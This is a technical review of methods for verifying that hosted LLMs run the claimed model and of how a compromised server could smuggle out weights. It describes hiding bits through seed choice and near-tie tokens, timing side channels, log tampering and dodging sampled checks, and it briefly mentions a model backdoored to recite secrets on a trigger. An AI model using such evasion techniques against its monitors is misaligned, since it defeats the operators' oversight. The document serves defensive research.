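If the provider sends extra data, the verifier can compare activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token before the logits. Activations differ slightly between two machines running the correct model, but a compressed model's activations are clearly different, even when it produces the same token. Every token therefore provides evidence, whereas most tokens in a seeded replay provide almost none.

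According to *TOPLOC* (Ong, 2025), the activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B take up 262 kilobytes. Its method reduces this to 258 bytes by encoding the information as a polynomial. *TOPLOC* reports that the resulting fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false positives.

Activation-DiFR, the version that Karvonen and colleagues developed, uses a random projection. The two sides share a random matrix $P$ that turns an activation vector $a$, with 4,096 or more entries, into a vector with only $k$ entries. The provider sends $Pa$, and the verifier computes $P\hat a$ from its own activations and measures the distance

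$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2.$$

This works because random projections approximately preserve the distances between vectors (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). With $k = 8$, the provider sends eight numbers per token, and it can save more space by sending them for only some tokens.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, and 16 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 1.0000. The stricter figures were 0.985 and 0.998. A seeded replay needed hundreds or thousands of tokens to detect the same faults. Activation-DiFR also needed less data than TOPLOC. When the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

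Fingerprints can't show how the provider chose its tokens, so the activation detector can't detect a wrong seed. With eight tokens, its AUC for that fault is nevertheless 0.87, although the stricter figure is 0.507, or practically chance. Karvonen and colleagues describe a side effect that could explain the higher number. The honest pool mixes several kinds of hardware while each faulty provider uses only one, so a classifier can learn to recognise the hardware instead of the fault.

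Karvonen and colleagues argue that forging fingerprints for a cheaper model's text isn't worthwhile, because the provider still has to pay to run the correct model. This argument is only partly convincing, because a prefill pass costs a fraction of what generation does. However, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports that the same kind of forgery, for a related type of fingerprint, had a running time within about 3 per cent of honest service on its own setup. A cheating provider's savings probably depend on how it organises the work.

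Projects that rely on fingerprints therefore need another check for sampling. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on text generated by untrusted outside computers. The project's validators used TOPLOC to check the computation and ran separate tests on the sampling and the data.

### Auditing public services at temperature zero

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature-zero requests, which need no shared seed, to audit five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran four versions of the model themselves (full 16-bit precision, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights) to measure each version's average margin. They then sent the same 2,000 prompts to each service and scored about 500,000 tokens from each.

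Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit model and the 8-bit cache, consistent with the near-16-bit precision it advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Karvonen and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of a different specification and make no claim about quality. Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message before it reaches the model, with an older system prompt. The researchers think this probably accounts for a large part of the difference, though they did not measure how much.

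*AgentProv* (2026) warns of the same difficulty in text-based tests, which can wrongly indicate that a provider has substituted another model if the provider adds its own system prompt. The paper proposes comparing which tools a model chooses to call, since many services for AI agents discard the text around a tool call and the choice of tool may be all that an auditor can see. The test groups these choices by type of request and measures the squared distance between the service's frequencies and the reference's. It needs no seed, but like the other distribution tests it can't show whether any particular choice was correct.

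An audit at temperature zero has become very cheap. *token-difr*, a software package built on the method, sends 100 prompts to a provider, collects up to 200 tokens for each, and checks them against a second service that returns log-probabilities for text it is given. The documentation puts the cost at under two cents and says that most providers match on at least 95 per cent of tokens. It also lists how far various causes typically lower the match rate:

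| Cause | Typical drop in match rate |
|---|---|
| A different model | 20 points or more |
| A different system prompt | 5 to 20 points |
| A different tokenisation format | 1 to 5 points |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 1 to 3 points |
| Converting the text back into tokens | 1 to 3 points |

A provider that swaps the model should be obvious, but one that compresses it gets results much like those of an honest provider whose text the verifier has converted back into tokens. The package suggests comparing providers with one another, since one scoring 94 per cent stands out when the others reach 98. This comparison fails if most providers compress the model, because the lower score is then normal. The reference service must also be trustworthy, and the documentation recommends checking it against the developer's own service or a local copy.

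The documentation also treats tokens as independent observations and reports that match rates vary by only about 0.1 points between runs, which is roughly what independence would predict for 20,000 tokens. But honest mismatches cluster in some responses, so a new set of prompts could shift the rate by more.

Other work has studied how differences between providers affect users. Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to different providers. They concluded in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that using an open model at temperature zero is not enough to make such research reproducible. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a blog audit by collectgarbage of services offering the GLM 5.2 model, began with signs that 4-bit versions sometimes failed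 to stop. Some answers were more than twice as long as the 8-bit version's, and one reached the 65,000-token limit without answering the question. A customer who pays by the token could therefore spend more on the 4-bit version, even though each token costs less.

None of these temperature-zero checks tests the sampler. A provider could get a perfect score and still apply the wrong temperature or top-p to ordinary requests, or have a bug in its random selection. *token-difr* is limited to temperature zero because providers have no common standard for sampling seeds.

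## What has to be trusted: the seed, the log and the choice of responses to check

A replay can show that a response follows from its seed but doesn't reveal how the provider got the seed. A provider that can choose the seed can discard any honest output it dislikes and try another seed. In the three-token example, a provider that wants to return B tries seeds until one selects B, which takes about 2.5 attempts on average, and then records that seed. The verifier finds that B is the prescribed token and gives it a margin of zero.

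### Hiding a message in the choice of seed

Suppose an intruder and an accomplice agree to read the last ten bits of each response's hash as a hidden message. The intruder generates the response with one seed after another until the hash ends in the right bits, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. The model does produce this text from the final seed, so every token matches and the replay check passes.

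Generating a thousand full responses to send ten bits takes a lot of computation, but the intruder can avoid most of it. They choose an opening of a few words that encodes the message, run the model over it once to get the logits, and then test seeds with the sampler alone. If the model gives the opening a probability of one in a million, they need about a million tests, each little more than adding noise to a few dozen logits. Once a seed yields the opening, the model generates the rest of the response as usual. Choosing among a million such openings conveys about 20 bits.

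Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a terabyte of outgoing text per day, with responses averaging two kilobytes. That is 500 million responses a day. If each carried 20 hidden bits, copying out the one-terabyte model would take about 800 days, while a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 13 responses.

The leak is much faster if the intruder can also manipulate the generator at each position, because they can then select any token that the filters allow. A provider with no secret to leak could also exploit being free to choose the seed, for example by generating several correctly sampled answers and returning the shortest.

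### Who draws the seed, and how the software expands it

The basic remedy is for a trusted party to draw the seed and bind it to the request before generation starts. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, an API server stands between the users and the machines that run the model. It could draw and bind the seed, but it would also have to limit and record retries. Otherwise a compromised machine could falsely report crashes and request new seeds until one produced the output an attacker wanted. Temperature and filter settings must stay fixed during a session for the same reason. These measures add one more component that has to be secure and give customers less control over their settings.

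Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about whether customers may choose seeds. They allow it as a worst case in their threat model, but rule it out in their trust assumptions and advise against it in their recommendations. Their formal security game uses a random seed, so the proofs don't cover chosen seeds. Letting the customer choose is less dangerous than letting the provider choose, since a customer who hasn't yet seen the secret can't encode it in the seed. But an accomplice could search for prompts and seeds that produce many near-ties, which would leave more room for a hidden message.

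To prevent such searches, the software can use a long seed $\sigma$ and compute the random numbers from $H(K, \sigma)$, where $K$ is a secret key and $H$ is a secure hash function. Someone who knows $\sigma$ but not $K$ can't predict the random numbers. This requires changing the sampler in ordinary serving software, and the operator has to protect the key while making it available to the verifier.

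A key alone doesn't prevent retries. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) describes the same weakness in verifiable random functions, keyed functions whose owner can prove that an output is correct. For a given key, each input has only one output, but anyone who can compute the outputs and influence the input can try many inputs and submit the one with the most favourable output. The seed therefore has to come from a party that gains nothing by choosing it.

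The software can also make the randomness for each token depend on the text so far by computing $H(K, \sigma, x)$, where $x$ contains the prompt and all previous tokens. If the noise depends only on the position, an intruder who knows the seed can compute the noise for the whole response before it begins. If it also depends on the text, changing one token changes the noise at every later position, so the intruder has to explore each possible continuation separately. They can still do so if they hold the key and have enough time, which is why Rinberg and colleagues suggest requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed.

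The verifier can still check the response in one prefill pass, because it has all the recorded tokens. But the log must contain the exact token IDs, because if it held only the text, the verifier might split a word into different tokens, and all the noise after that word would be wrong.

An accomplice who knows the seed can work out which tokens the verifier would have accepted. Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose that the API server expand the seed until it is longer than the response, so that the compromised machine can't fit the seed into its output. For a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the expanded seed takes up just over a kilobyte per request.

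In Rinberg and colleagues' strictest design, the key stays on a trusted system, which releases the randomness for each token only after the serving machine has committed to the previous one. The two machines must therefore communicate at every step, and generation stops if the trusted one fails. Rinberg and colleagues argue that these operations take little time compared with running the model, but they report no measurements.

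### Whether the serving machine can compute the noise in advance

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues call an attacker seed-aware if they can compute the seeded noise before choosing a token. Such an attacker knows which token the verifier will prescribe and how far ahead of the runner-up it is. A seed-blind attacker sees the logits but not the noise.

In the running example, the noise puts B 0.15 ahead of A. A seed-aware attacker can see this gap and return A only if the gap is small enough to pass for a rounding error. A seed-blind attacker sees only that the two logits are close. If they return A to signal a 0, they don't know whether A is the prescribed token, slightly behind it or several units behind it.

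With ordinary serving software, an intruder who controls the machine is seed-aware, because the sampler runs on that machine and needs the seed. Keeping the intruder seed-blind requires an isolated sampler, or a protocol that reveals the noise only after the machine has committed to its part of the computation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe the seed-aware case as a stress test, but they do not assume that a seed stays secret on a fully compromised server. The seed-aware case is therefore the more realistic one for most existing installations.

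### The verifier and the log

A compromised verifier can approve anything. It also holds a full copy of the weights, which gives an intruder a second place to steal them from. Rinberg and colleagues think the verifier is easier to protect than the serving machines because it doesn't need to be fast. It can run simple code on isolated hardware, or inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The operator can block all outgoing traffic except the verdict. Separate teams could also each run their own verifier, so that an intruder would have to compromise every verifier. The company could also use a copy of the software from before the break-in, but this only works if it knows when the break-in happened.

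The log has to contain every response that leaves the data centre, exactly as the customer received it, along with its prompt, seed, settings, and model and software versions. The intruder can hide the message in any response that bypasses the log. If the intruder can write false entries, they can also log the correctly sampled response and send the customer a different one, and the replay would find nothing wrong because it checks only the logged text.

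Rinberg and colleagues propose a rule that no message may leave without a matching request, which limits traffic outside the log. To reveal later changes, they suggest storing the records in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which altering any record changes the top hash. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they have seen, so an intruder would have to compromise many machines to rewrite the log. However, the tree can't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. The component that writes the log must therefore see the actual outgoing traffic and be outside the intruder's control.

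### Leaks that leave every token correct

A replay examines only tokens, so it can't detect a message in anything else. A compromised server could return the prescribed token every time and signal a 1 bit by waiting a few milliseconds longer before sending it. Rinberg and colleagues assume that such side channels don't exist, and recommend sending tokens at a steady pace, padding or cutting messages to standard lengths, and running sensitive jobs on separate machines. To keep a steady pace, the server has to hold back tokens that are ready early, so customers wait longer. An attacker could also steal the weights through a developer's account or from a backup, without sending them through the model's output.

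They also advise against revealing log-probabilities, which an accomplice can use to reconstruct the intruder's code. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues checked three commercial interfaces in August 2026. Anthropic's had no field for log-probabilities, OpenAI's feature list for GPT-5.6 didn't mention them, and Google had marked its controls for them as deprecated for Gemini 3.x. Withholding log-probabilities blocks the decoders used in their experiments, but an intruder could still leak information with a slower code that needs only the text. It also deprives customers of evidence they could use to detect changes in a service.

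A model trained to reveal secrets passes the check. If someone has trained the model to recite a password in response to a certain phrase, the verifier's copy will assign the same high probability to the password. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme covers a malicious serving system but not a model designed to give away its own weights. The scheme also can't stop a customer from training a rival model on honestly generated answers.

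### Choosing which responses to check

Checking every response would take a lot of compute, so the verifier picks some at random. An intruder can hide the message in responses that won't be checked if they can predict the selection, or keep the responses containing the message from being picked if they can influence it.

Election auditors, who face a similar problem, fix the list of ballots before drawing a public random seed for the sample, according to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026). A related method for audits uses a beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers. The party under audit first publishes a statement $S$, and the seed is the hash of $S$ together with a later beacon value $R$, so anyone can repeat the draw afterwards. The party can't adjust $S$ to get a sample that suits it, because $R$ doesn't exist yet when it commits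 to $S$.

The log must be fixed before the responses to check are selected. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns cryptographic proofs for randomly chosen parts of a model's computation, simulates an adversary who falsifies one intermediate result, which invalidates two neighbouring parts. The adversary keeps recommitting to new versions of the false result until the sample misses both parts. A log that an intruder could revise after seeing the selection would have the same weakness.

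Rinberg and colleagues require a private process for choosing which responses to check, but a public draw should also work if it happens after the responses have been sent and the log is sealed. By then the intruder can no longer move the hidden message to responses that won't be checked. However, any data hidden in the responses has already been stolen.

### How many responses to check

If a share $p$ of responses is affected and the verifier checks $n$ at random, the number of affected responses in the sample, $X$, follows a binomial distribution. The chance of drawing none is $(1-p)^n$. For a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one,

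$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.99, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ = 1 per cent, this gives 459, which Rinberg and colleagues round to 460. A verifier that needs at least $k$ affected responses has to satisfy

$$\Pr(X \ge k) = 1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \ge 0.99.$$

For $k = 100$ and the same $p$, they give 12,460 checks. A sample of that size contains about 125 affected responses on average, and the margin above $k$ allows for samples that happen to contain fewer.

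These numbers don't depend on the total traffic, so the verifier only has to check a small fraction of a large service's responses. Drawing 1,000 affected responses with the same confidence would take roughly 108,000 checks, or about one in 4,600 of the 500 million daily messages in the earlier example. The verifier needs more checks when affected responses are rarer. If one response in 1,000 is affected, it takes about 4,600 checks to draw at least one.

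The formula gives the chance that the verifier draws an affected response, whether or not the replay detects it. If the replay detects only one in five, the effective share of affected responses falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent, and the verifier needs about 2,300 checks for a 99 per cent chance of catching one. Sampling also works poorly against a secret small enough to fit in a few responses. If there are only 13, the verifier would have to check about 30 per cent of all traffic for a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them.

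### Who can run the check today

A full replay needs the weights, the sampling code and a seed that the verifier can reproduce. The developer of a closed model has the weights and code and can add a seed, so it can check its own service now. A customer of an open-weight model can do the same if the provider runs known sampling code, such as vLLM's, and lets the customer set the seed. Without a seed, the customer must rely on cross-entropy checks or temperature-zero requests.

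A seed setting on a closed service is much less useful. Customers without the weights can only test whether the service gives the same response again, and it may not. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. They arranged the responses in a tree that branches wherever two responses with the same beginning continue differently. About 5 per cent of the points in the tree had two continuations, and 0.2 per cent had more. In a local test with Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, only 0.2 per cent of the points branched. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the hosted environment, but the two tests also used different models.

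*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to audit closed models without revealing them. The provider publishes a hash that commits it to a model. For each response, it stores the logits at every choice of token or expert and sends the user a commitment to them. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, sends random queries and can later demand a cryptographic proof for those queries. The paper estimates the storage at about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and the provider can delete the data after a deadline if nobody requests an audit. The published hash prevents the provider from switching models later, but it doesn't prevent the provider from committing to a weaker model at the start.

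According to Alves and colleagues, an EigenAI client signs a request that fixes the seed, the software package, the GPU type and the sampling settings. The operator returns the output with the seed and a signed receipt containing hashes of the request and output. It also publishes the receipt with an encrypted copy of the request and output, so that others can repeat the run during a limited challenge period. Since the client chooses the seed beforehand and the platform aims for exact repeatability, only one output is correct and the operator has nothing to gain from retrying.

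The receipt proves what the operator claimed to have done, but only a repeated run can show whether the claim is true. The protocol by Alves and colleagues also doesn't guarantee that the text is hidden from the operator, who runs the model and then encrypts both the request and the output. They state in one place that operators never see the unencrypted text, but that would require protected hardware on the operator's side too, and the protocol makes evidence of such hardware optional.

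Because the operator can lose its deposit, a small number of checks may be enough. If cheating earns the operator $G$, a successful challenge costs it the deposit $S$, and the probability of a challenge is $\pi$, cheating loses money on average when

$$(1-\pi)G - \pi S < 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi > \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

With a possible gain of $1,000 from cheating and a deposit of $100,000, a challenge rate of 1 per cent is just enough to deter an operator. The platform also offers cheaper "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat a run. These verifiers can't impose a penalty, so the audits deter an operator only if someone follows up a mismatch with a formal challenge.

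## Classifying tokens by likelihood and logit rank to limit hidden information

A server can hide information in a response only if it could have sent a different one. If the prompt, settings and seed leave only one acceptable response, the server must send it whatever the secret is, so the response reveals nothing about the secret. A choice among $N$ acceptable responses can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is one bit for two responses and two bits for four. This limit depends only on the number of acceptable responses, so it applies to every hiding method, including unknown ones. Rinberg and colleagues prefer it to testing particular attacks, because a capable intruder may use one they didn't anticipate.

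### The admissible set

To count the options, the verifier computes the fixed-seed likelihood $\hat\pi_t(i)$ of each token $i$ at position $t$, which estimates how often rounding errors alone would make an honest machine return that token. The admissible set contains the tokens whose likelihood reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_t(\tau) = \{\, i : \hat\pi_t(i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

An intruder who wants to avoid flags has to choose from this set at every position, so a response can carry at most

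$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t(\tau)|$$

hidden bits. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the capacity in bits per token.

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens. At 20 positions, two nearly tied tokens are admissible, and at the other 980 only the prescribed token is. Each near-tie can carry one bit and the other positions carry none, so the response can hide at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. Without a check, a server with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could convey 16.6 bits per token, or 16,600 bits in total.

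Raising the threshold shrinks the sets but makes the verifier flag more honest tokens. In the three-token example, with errors of standard deviation 0.1 on every logit, the likelihoods were 86 per cent for B, 14 per cent for A and almost zero for C. A threshold of 1 per cent admits A and B, which is enough to hide one bit. Raising it to 20 per cent admits only B, so no information can be hidden at this position without being flagged, but an honest machine would return A here about one time in seven, and the verifier would flag it each time.

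The admissible sets later in a response depend on the tokens already sent, so the sum applies to one text only. The limit on an intruder is the average of this sum over the responses they send, which can be higher than the average for ordinary traffic. For example, an accomplice could look for prompts that produce many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues say it is still an open question how large the sets become for such prompts.

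A better detector can't reduce the capacity for hidden information to zero while honest responses still vary. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn for this. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for any efficient detector, there is a way to hide almost as many bits as the randomness of honest output allows while being flagged hardly more often than honest text. The theorem doesn't account for how much computation this would take. But it explains why sharing the seed helps so much, since the seed fixes the sampling randomness and leaves only rounding noise to hide information in.

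Rinberg and colleagues suggest shrinking the sets further by having the server recognise near-ties and settle them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This seems only to move the problem. If the server returns A whenever the sums for A and B are within 0.1 of each other, A wins unless B leads by at least 0.1, so the dividing line moves from a lead of zero to a lead of 0.1. Rounding errors can still put the two machines on opposite sides of the new line, about as often as before. Exactly repeatable computation solves the problem, because every admissible set then has only one member.

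### Honest tokens with the worst score

A likelihood threshold works well only if honest tokens rarely score badly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues found that roughly 0.1 per cent of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score, the same as many improbable tokens. If the verifier rejects that score, it flags about one honest token in 1,000, or one for every two responses of 500 tokens. If it accepts that score, it also accepts the improbable tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary, and the capacity for hidden information rises to about 16 bits per token.

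Rinberg and colleagues attribute this to imperfect calibration of their estimate. The bell curve is a likely cause, because it gives large errors almost no probability, even though a switch between experts can produce them in a model like this one.

Their remedy is a second measurement, the logit rank, which can separate tokens tied on likelihood score. A token's logit rank is its place when the verifier orders the vocabulary by raw logit, before temperature, noise and filtering. Most honest tokens rank within about the top 16. An honest token with a very poor likelihood score is usually a sensible word with a high logit, while most of the tokens tied with it make no sense in context and rank in the thousands.

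### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

The classifier uses the likelihood threshold $\tau$ and a rank cutoff $R$, which is 8 in the main results. Rinberg and colleagues also charge each class with a number of hidden bits, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary:

| Class | Fixed-seed likelihood | Logit rank | Hidden bits charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $\tau$ or higher | any | $\log_2 \lvert A_t \rvert$ |
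| Suspicious | below $\tau$ | within the top $R$ | $\log_2 R$, or 3 bits for a cutoff of 8 |
| Dangerous | below $\tau$ | outside the top $R$ | $\log_2 V$, or about 16 bits |

These rules follow the paper's pseudocode, which checks the likelihood first. The formula in the main text instead classifies every token outside the top $R$ as dangerous, including those it has already classified as safe. The pseudocode must be the intended version, because Gumbel noise sometimes lifts a token of rank 20 into first place, and an honest server then has to return it.

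Tokens in the suspicious class do not warrant an immediate alarm. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that an operator log them and look for patterns, or slow down the users or processors that produce many of them.

They describe adding ranks as a strict improvement, with no more false positives than before and less hidden information. Their way of counting makes this almost inevitable. Without ranks, every token below the likelihood threshold is classed as dangerous. With ranks, some of those tokens are classed as suspicious instead, so they no longer count as false positives, and each adds 3 bits to the hidden-information total rather than 16. Neither figure can rise, whatever the data. The more substantial benefit is that honest tokens rarely fail both tests, so a verifier can treat a token that fails both much more severely.

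A token's rank does not depend on the seed. In the three-token example, C is practically impossible as an honest mistake, but it has rank 3, so the classifier labels it suspicious rather than dangerous. A server that ignored the seed and always returned one of the eight highest-ranked tokens would never produce a dangerous token, but it would produce many suspicious ones, so the verifier has to track how often they occur.

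Rinberg and colleagues also propose combining the two measurements in a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. This would avoid the abrupt changes of the three-class rules, under which a token just below the likelihood threshold is suspicious at rank 8 and dangerous at rank 9, though the two cases barely differ. A regression could also let a very poor likelihood outweigh a good rank, which would help with tokens like C. But it would need training on examples of tampered text, and might work poorly on other kinds of tampering. Rinberg and colleagues report no results for it, and point out that separate classes make it easier to limit the hidden information.

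### Bits that the classes leave out

The formula assigns too few bits to suspicious tokens. With a cutoff of 1, it assigns each one $\log_2 1$, or zero, bits. But suppose the seed prescribes the token of rank 2, and the top-ranked token is not admissible. A server willing to send a suspicious token can send either of the two, and that choice can convey a bit, even though the formula assigns zero bits to both options.

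The same problem arises with a cutoff of 8, because the positions of the suspicious tokens can also carry information. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, with one admissible token at every position, and the server returns suspicious tokens at five of those positions. The classifier counts 15 bits of hidden information. But there are about eight trillion ways to choose the five positions, which can encode 43 bits, and the choice among the seven other top-ranked tokens at each of the five adds another 14. The total is 57 bits, almost four times the classifier's count.

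The limit also assumes that the intruder sends suspicious tokens no more often than an honest server. If a server could return them at every position, it could choose among at least eight tokens each time and convey 3 bits per token, nearly a fifth of the unrestricted maximum. The low figures in the experiment therefore depend on a separate rule restricting how many suspicious tokens a server can send. Rinberg and colleagues leave that rule to the operator because they don't know whether an intruder would concentrate a message in one user's responses or spread it over many.

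### The 2025 experiment

To estimate the capacity in practice, Rinberg and colleagues measured admissible sets on honest text. They used 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and generated up to 500 tokens for each, for a total of at most 250,000 tokens per model. The four models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. All ran in vLLM with temperature 1, top-k 50, top-p 0.95 and a fixed seed.

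The researchers scored the tokens under a range of likelihood thresholds and assumed error sizes. For the main result, they kept only combinations that labelled less than 0.5 per cent of honest tokens as suspicious, then chose those with the best trade-off between false positives and capacity for hidden information. They ran no attack, so the experiment shows how much information an attacker could hide but not how often the check would catch one.

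For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden information came to less than 0.5 per cent of what the server could convey if it were free to pick any token in the vocabulary at every position. That maximum is estimated at about 16 bits per token, so the hidden information is less than 0.08 bits per token, or one bit in every 12 or 13 tokens. The headline slowdown of more than 200 times is the reciprocal of the 0.5 per cent figure. In the earlier example, copying out the one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

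The 16-bit baseline exaggerates the method's benefit, because a server that used all 16 bits would send random tokens, which any reader would notice. An intruder who has to write normal text can hide at most about as much information as the text's own randomness allows. Karvonen and colleagues measured an average cross-entropy of 0.27 on honest answers from the same model. If they used natural logarithms, as is customary, that is about 0.39 bits per token, or about five times the 0.08 bits that remain under the check. This ratio is a rough estimate, because the two groups used different prompts and some kinds of text are far more random than chat. Still, an operator who already filters out gibberish should expect a reduction much smaller than 200-fold.

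The 57 bits from the earlier calculation cast further doubt on the result. Five suspicious tokens in 1,000 is the experiment's 0.5 per cent ceiling. The classifier counts the information in them as about 0.09 per cent of the maximum, whereas a full count gives 0.36 per cent. At that rate of suspicious tokens, correcting the count could by itself raise a result from just under 0.5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent.

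The paper gives two false-positive rates for its headline result that differ by a factor of 100. The rate is below $10^{-2}$ in the abstract and $10^{-2}$ per cent in the list of contributions. The second is almost certainly right. The plots show the rate in per cent, so a value of $10^{-2}$ on the axis means 0.01 per cent, or one token in 10,000. The comparison with and without ranks also supports the lower rate. Likelihood alone is unreliable for about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens, so a verifier allowed to flag 1 per cent could flag all of them and would gain little from ranks.

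The false positive rate here counts only dangerous tokens. It excludes suspicious tokens, which can make up nearly 0.5 per cent of honest text and are about 50 times as common as dangerous ones. Even one dangerous token in 10,000 would be too many for the operator of a busy service to investigate individually, since it would affect about one in 20 responses of 500 tokens if the errors were evenly spread. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token, it went off in nearly every run of honest traffic.

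Rinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis without a rank cutoff and with cutoffs of 1, 4 and 8. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, every cutoff did better than none, as expected from their way of counting. They also tested three of the models on prompts of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a set of long-document tasks. The trade-off became slightly worse with longer prompts, an effect they describe as relatively minor.

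The value of slowing a leak depends on what the intruder wants and how quickly the operator can respond. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can step in from those that take days or weeks and those that take months or years. A model may be obsolete by the time a very slow leak is complete, so stretching a theft from one day to 200 can remove much of its value. A slowdown gives less protection to a small secret. At 0.08 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 3,200 tokens, or seven responses of about 500 tokens.

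### A limit when both sides know the seed

Rinberg and colleagues also prove three limits on hidden information, numbered 5.1 to 5.3 in the third version of the paper. They start from a game in which an intruder receives a seed and a random string of $n$ bits, which represents model weights that the intruder can't compress. The intruder has to convey the string to an accomplice in a response of $\ell$ tokens without setting off the check. A check is $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-secure if it flags an honest response with probability at most $\alpha$ and the intruder's chance of success is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of a blind guess.

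The game's assumptions favor the intruder, who can prepare with the accomplice and share unlimited secret information. Both also know the probabilities that the model gives to each response. Rinberg and colleagues defend this last assumption by noting that the accomplice might already have a stolen copy of a smaller model from the same service, or have trained an imitation on the service's answers.

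In Theorem 5.1 the accomplice also knows the seed. The check flags any response whose fixed-seed likelihood is below $2^{-\ell r}$, so $r$ is the amount of surprise, in bits per token, that it tolerates. The theorem gives

$$\alpha = V^{\ell} \cdot 2^{-\ell r}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{2^{\ell r} - 1}{2^{n}}.$$

The limit on $\varepsilon$ is sound because the likelihoods of all possible responses add up to 1, so at most $2^{\ell r}$ of them can have a likelihood of at least $2^{-\ell r}$. With $r = 1$ and a response of 500 tokens, the intruder has at most $2^{500}$ acceptable responses to choose from, and the chance of conveying a random string of 510 bits is at most about one in 1,000. This argument requires likelihoods that add up to 1, and estimated likelihoods may not. Counting the members of each admissible set avoids this problem.

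The bound on false alarms, $\alpha$, is too loose to be useful. It multiplies the number of possible responses by the highest likelihood a flagged response can have, as if every possible response were just below the threshold. With a vocabulary of 100,000, $r = 1$ and a single-token response, the bound is 50,000, although no probability can exceed 1. It falls to 1 only when $r$ reaches $\log_2 V$, about 16.6 bits. But at that threshold the other bound allows $V^\ell$ acceptable responses, which is all the possible responses. The theorem therefore never guarantees both a low false-alarm rate and a useful limit on hidden information.

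Rinberg and colleagues say that the actual figures are much better than this worst case for many prompts and seeds, but only the experiment, not the proof, supports this. An earlier version of the paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, included the limit on information but not the false-alarm bound.

### Tighter limits when the seed is secret

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 cover an accomplice who doesn't know the seed, on a service where the noise for each token depends on the text so far. Both use $p$, the probability over random seeds that a position has more than one admissible token, and $q$, the number of admissible tokens at such a position. Theorem 5.2 also requires the design in which a trusted system releases the noise one token at a time, so the intruder can't look ahead. Theorem 5.3 lets the intruder look ahead, but only a limited number of times. The paper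 gives these limits in bits per token:

$$\text{Theorem 5.2:}\quad \log_2 q - h(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2(q-1)$$

$$\text{Theorem 5.3:}\quad (p + \varepsilon)\log_2 q$$

The function $h$ is the binary entropy, $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$. The term $\varepsilon$ is now a small allowance for an intruder who searches for favourable responses.

Theorem 5.2 can give a much higher limit than Theorem 5.3, even though it restricts the intruder more and Rinberg and colleagues present it as the stronger result. If 2 per cent of positions have two admissible tokens, then $p = 0.02$ and $q = 2$. Since $h(0.98)$ is about 0.14 and the last term is zero, Theorem 5.2 allows 0.86 bits per token. Theorem 5.3 allows 0.02 plus the allowance, so without the allowance its limit is about 40 times lower.

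The mistake seems to be in how the formula treats positions without a choice. It is the standard capacity formula for a noisy channel that turns a symbol into a different one with probability $1-p$. With two symbols and $p = 0.02$, such a channel would reverse 98 per cent of all bits, and a recipient who knew this could recover most of the message by reading every bit the other way round. In the proof, however, a position without a choice produces a random symbol, and a random symbol is the right one in one case out of $q$. The error probability is therefore

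$$(1-p)\,\frac{q-1}{q},$$

or 0.49 in the example. At that error rate the recipient can hardly learn anything, and the capacity is only about 0.0003 bits per token. The table compares the formulas for $q = 2$, leaving out the allowance in Theorem 5.3:

| Share of positions with a choice, $p$ | Theorem 5.2 as printed | Theorem 5.2 with the corrected error probability | Theorem 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
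| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
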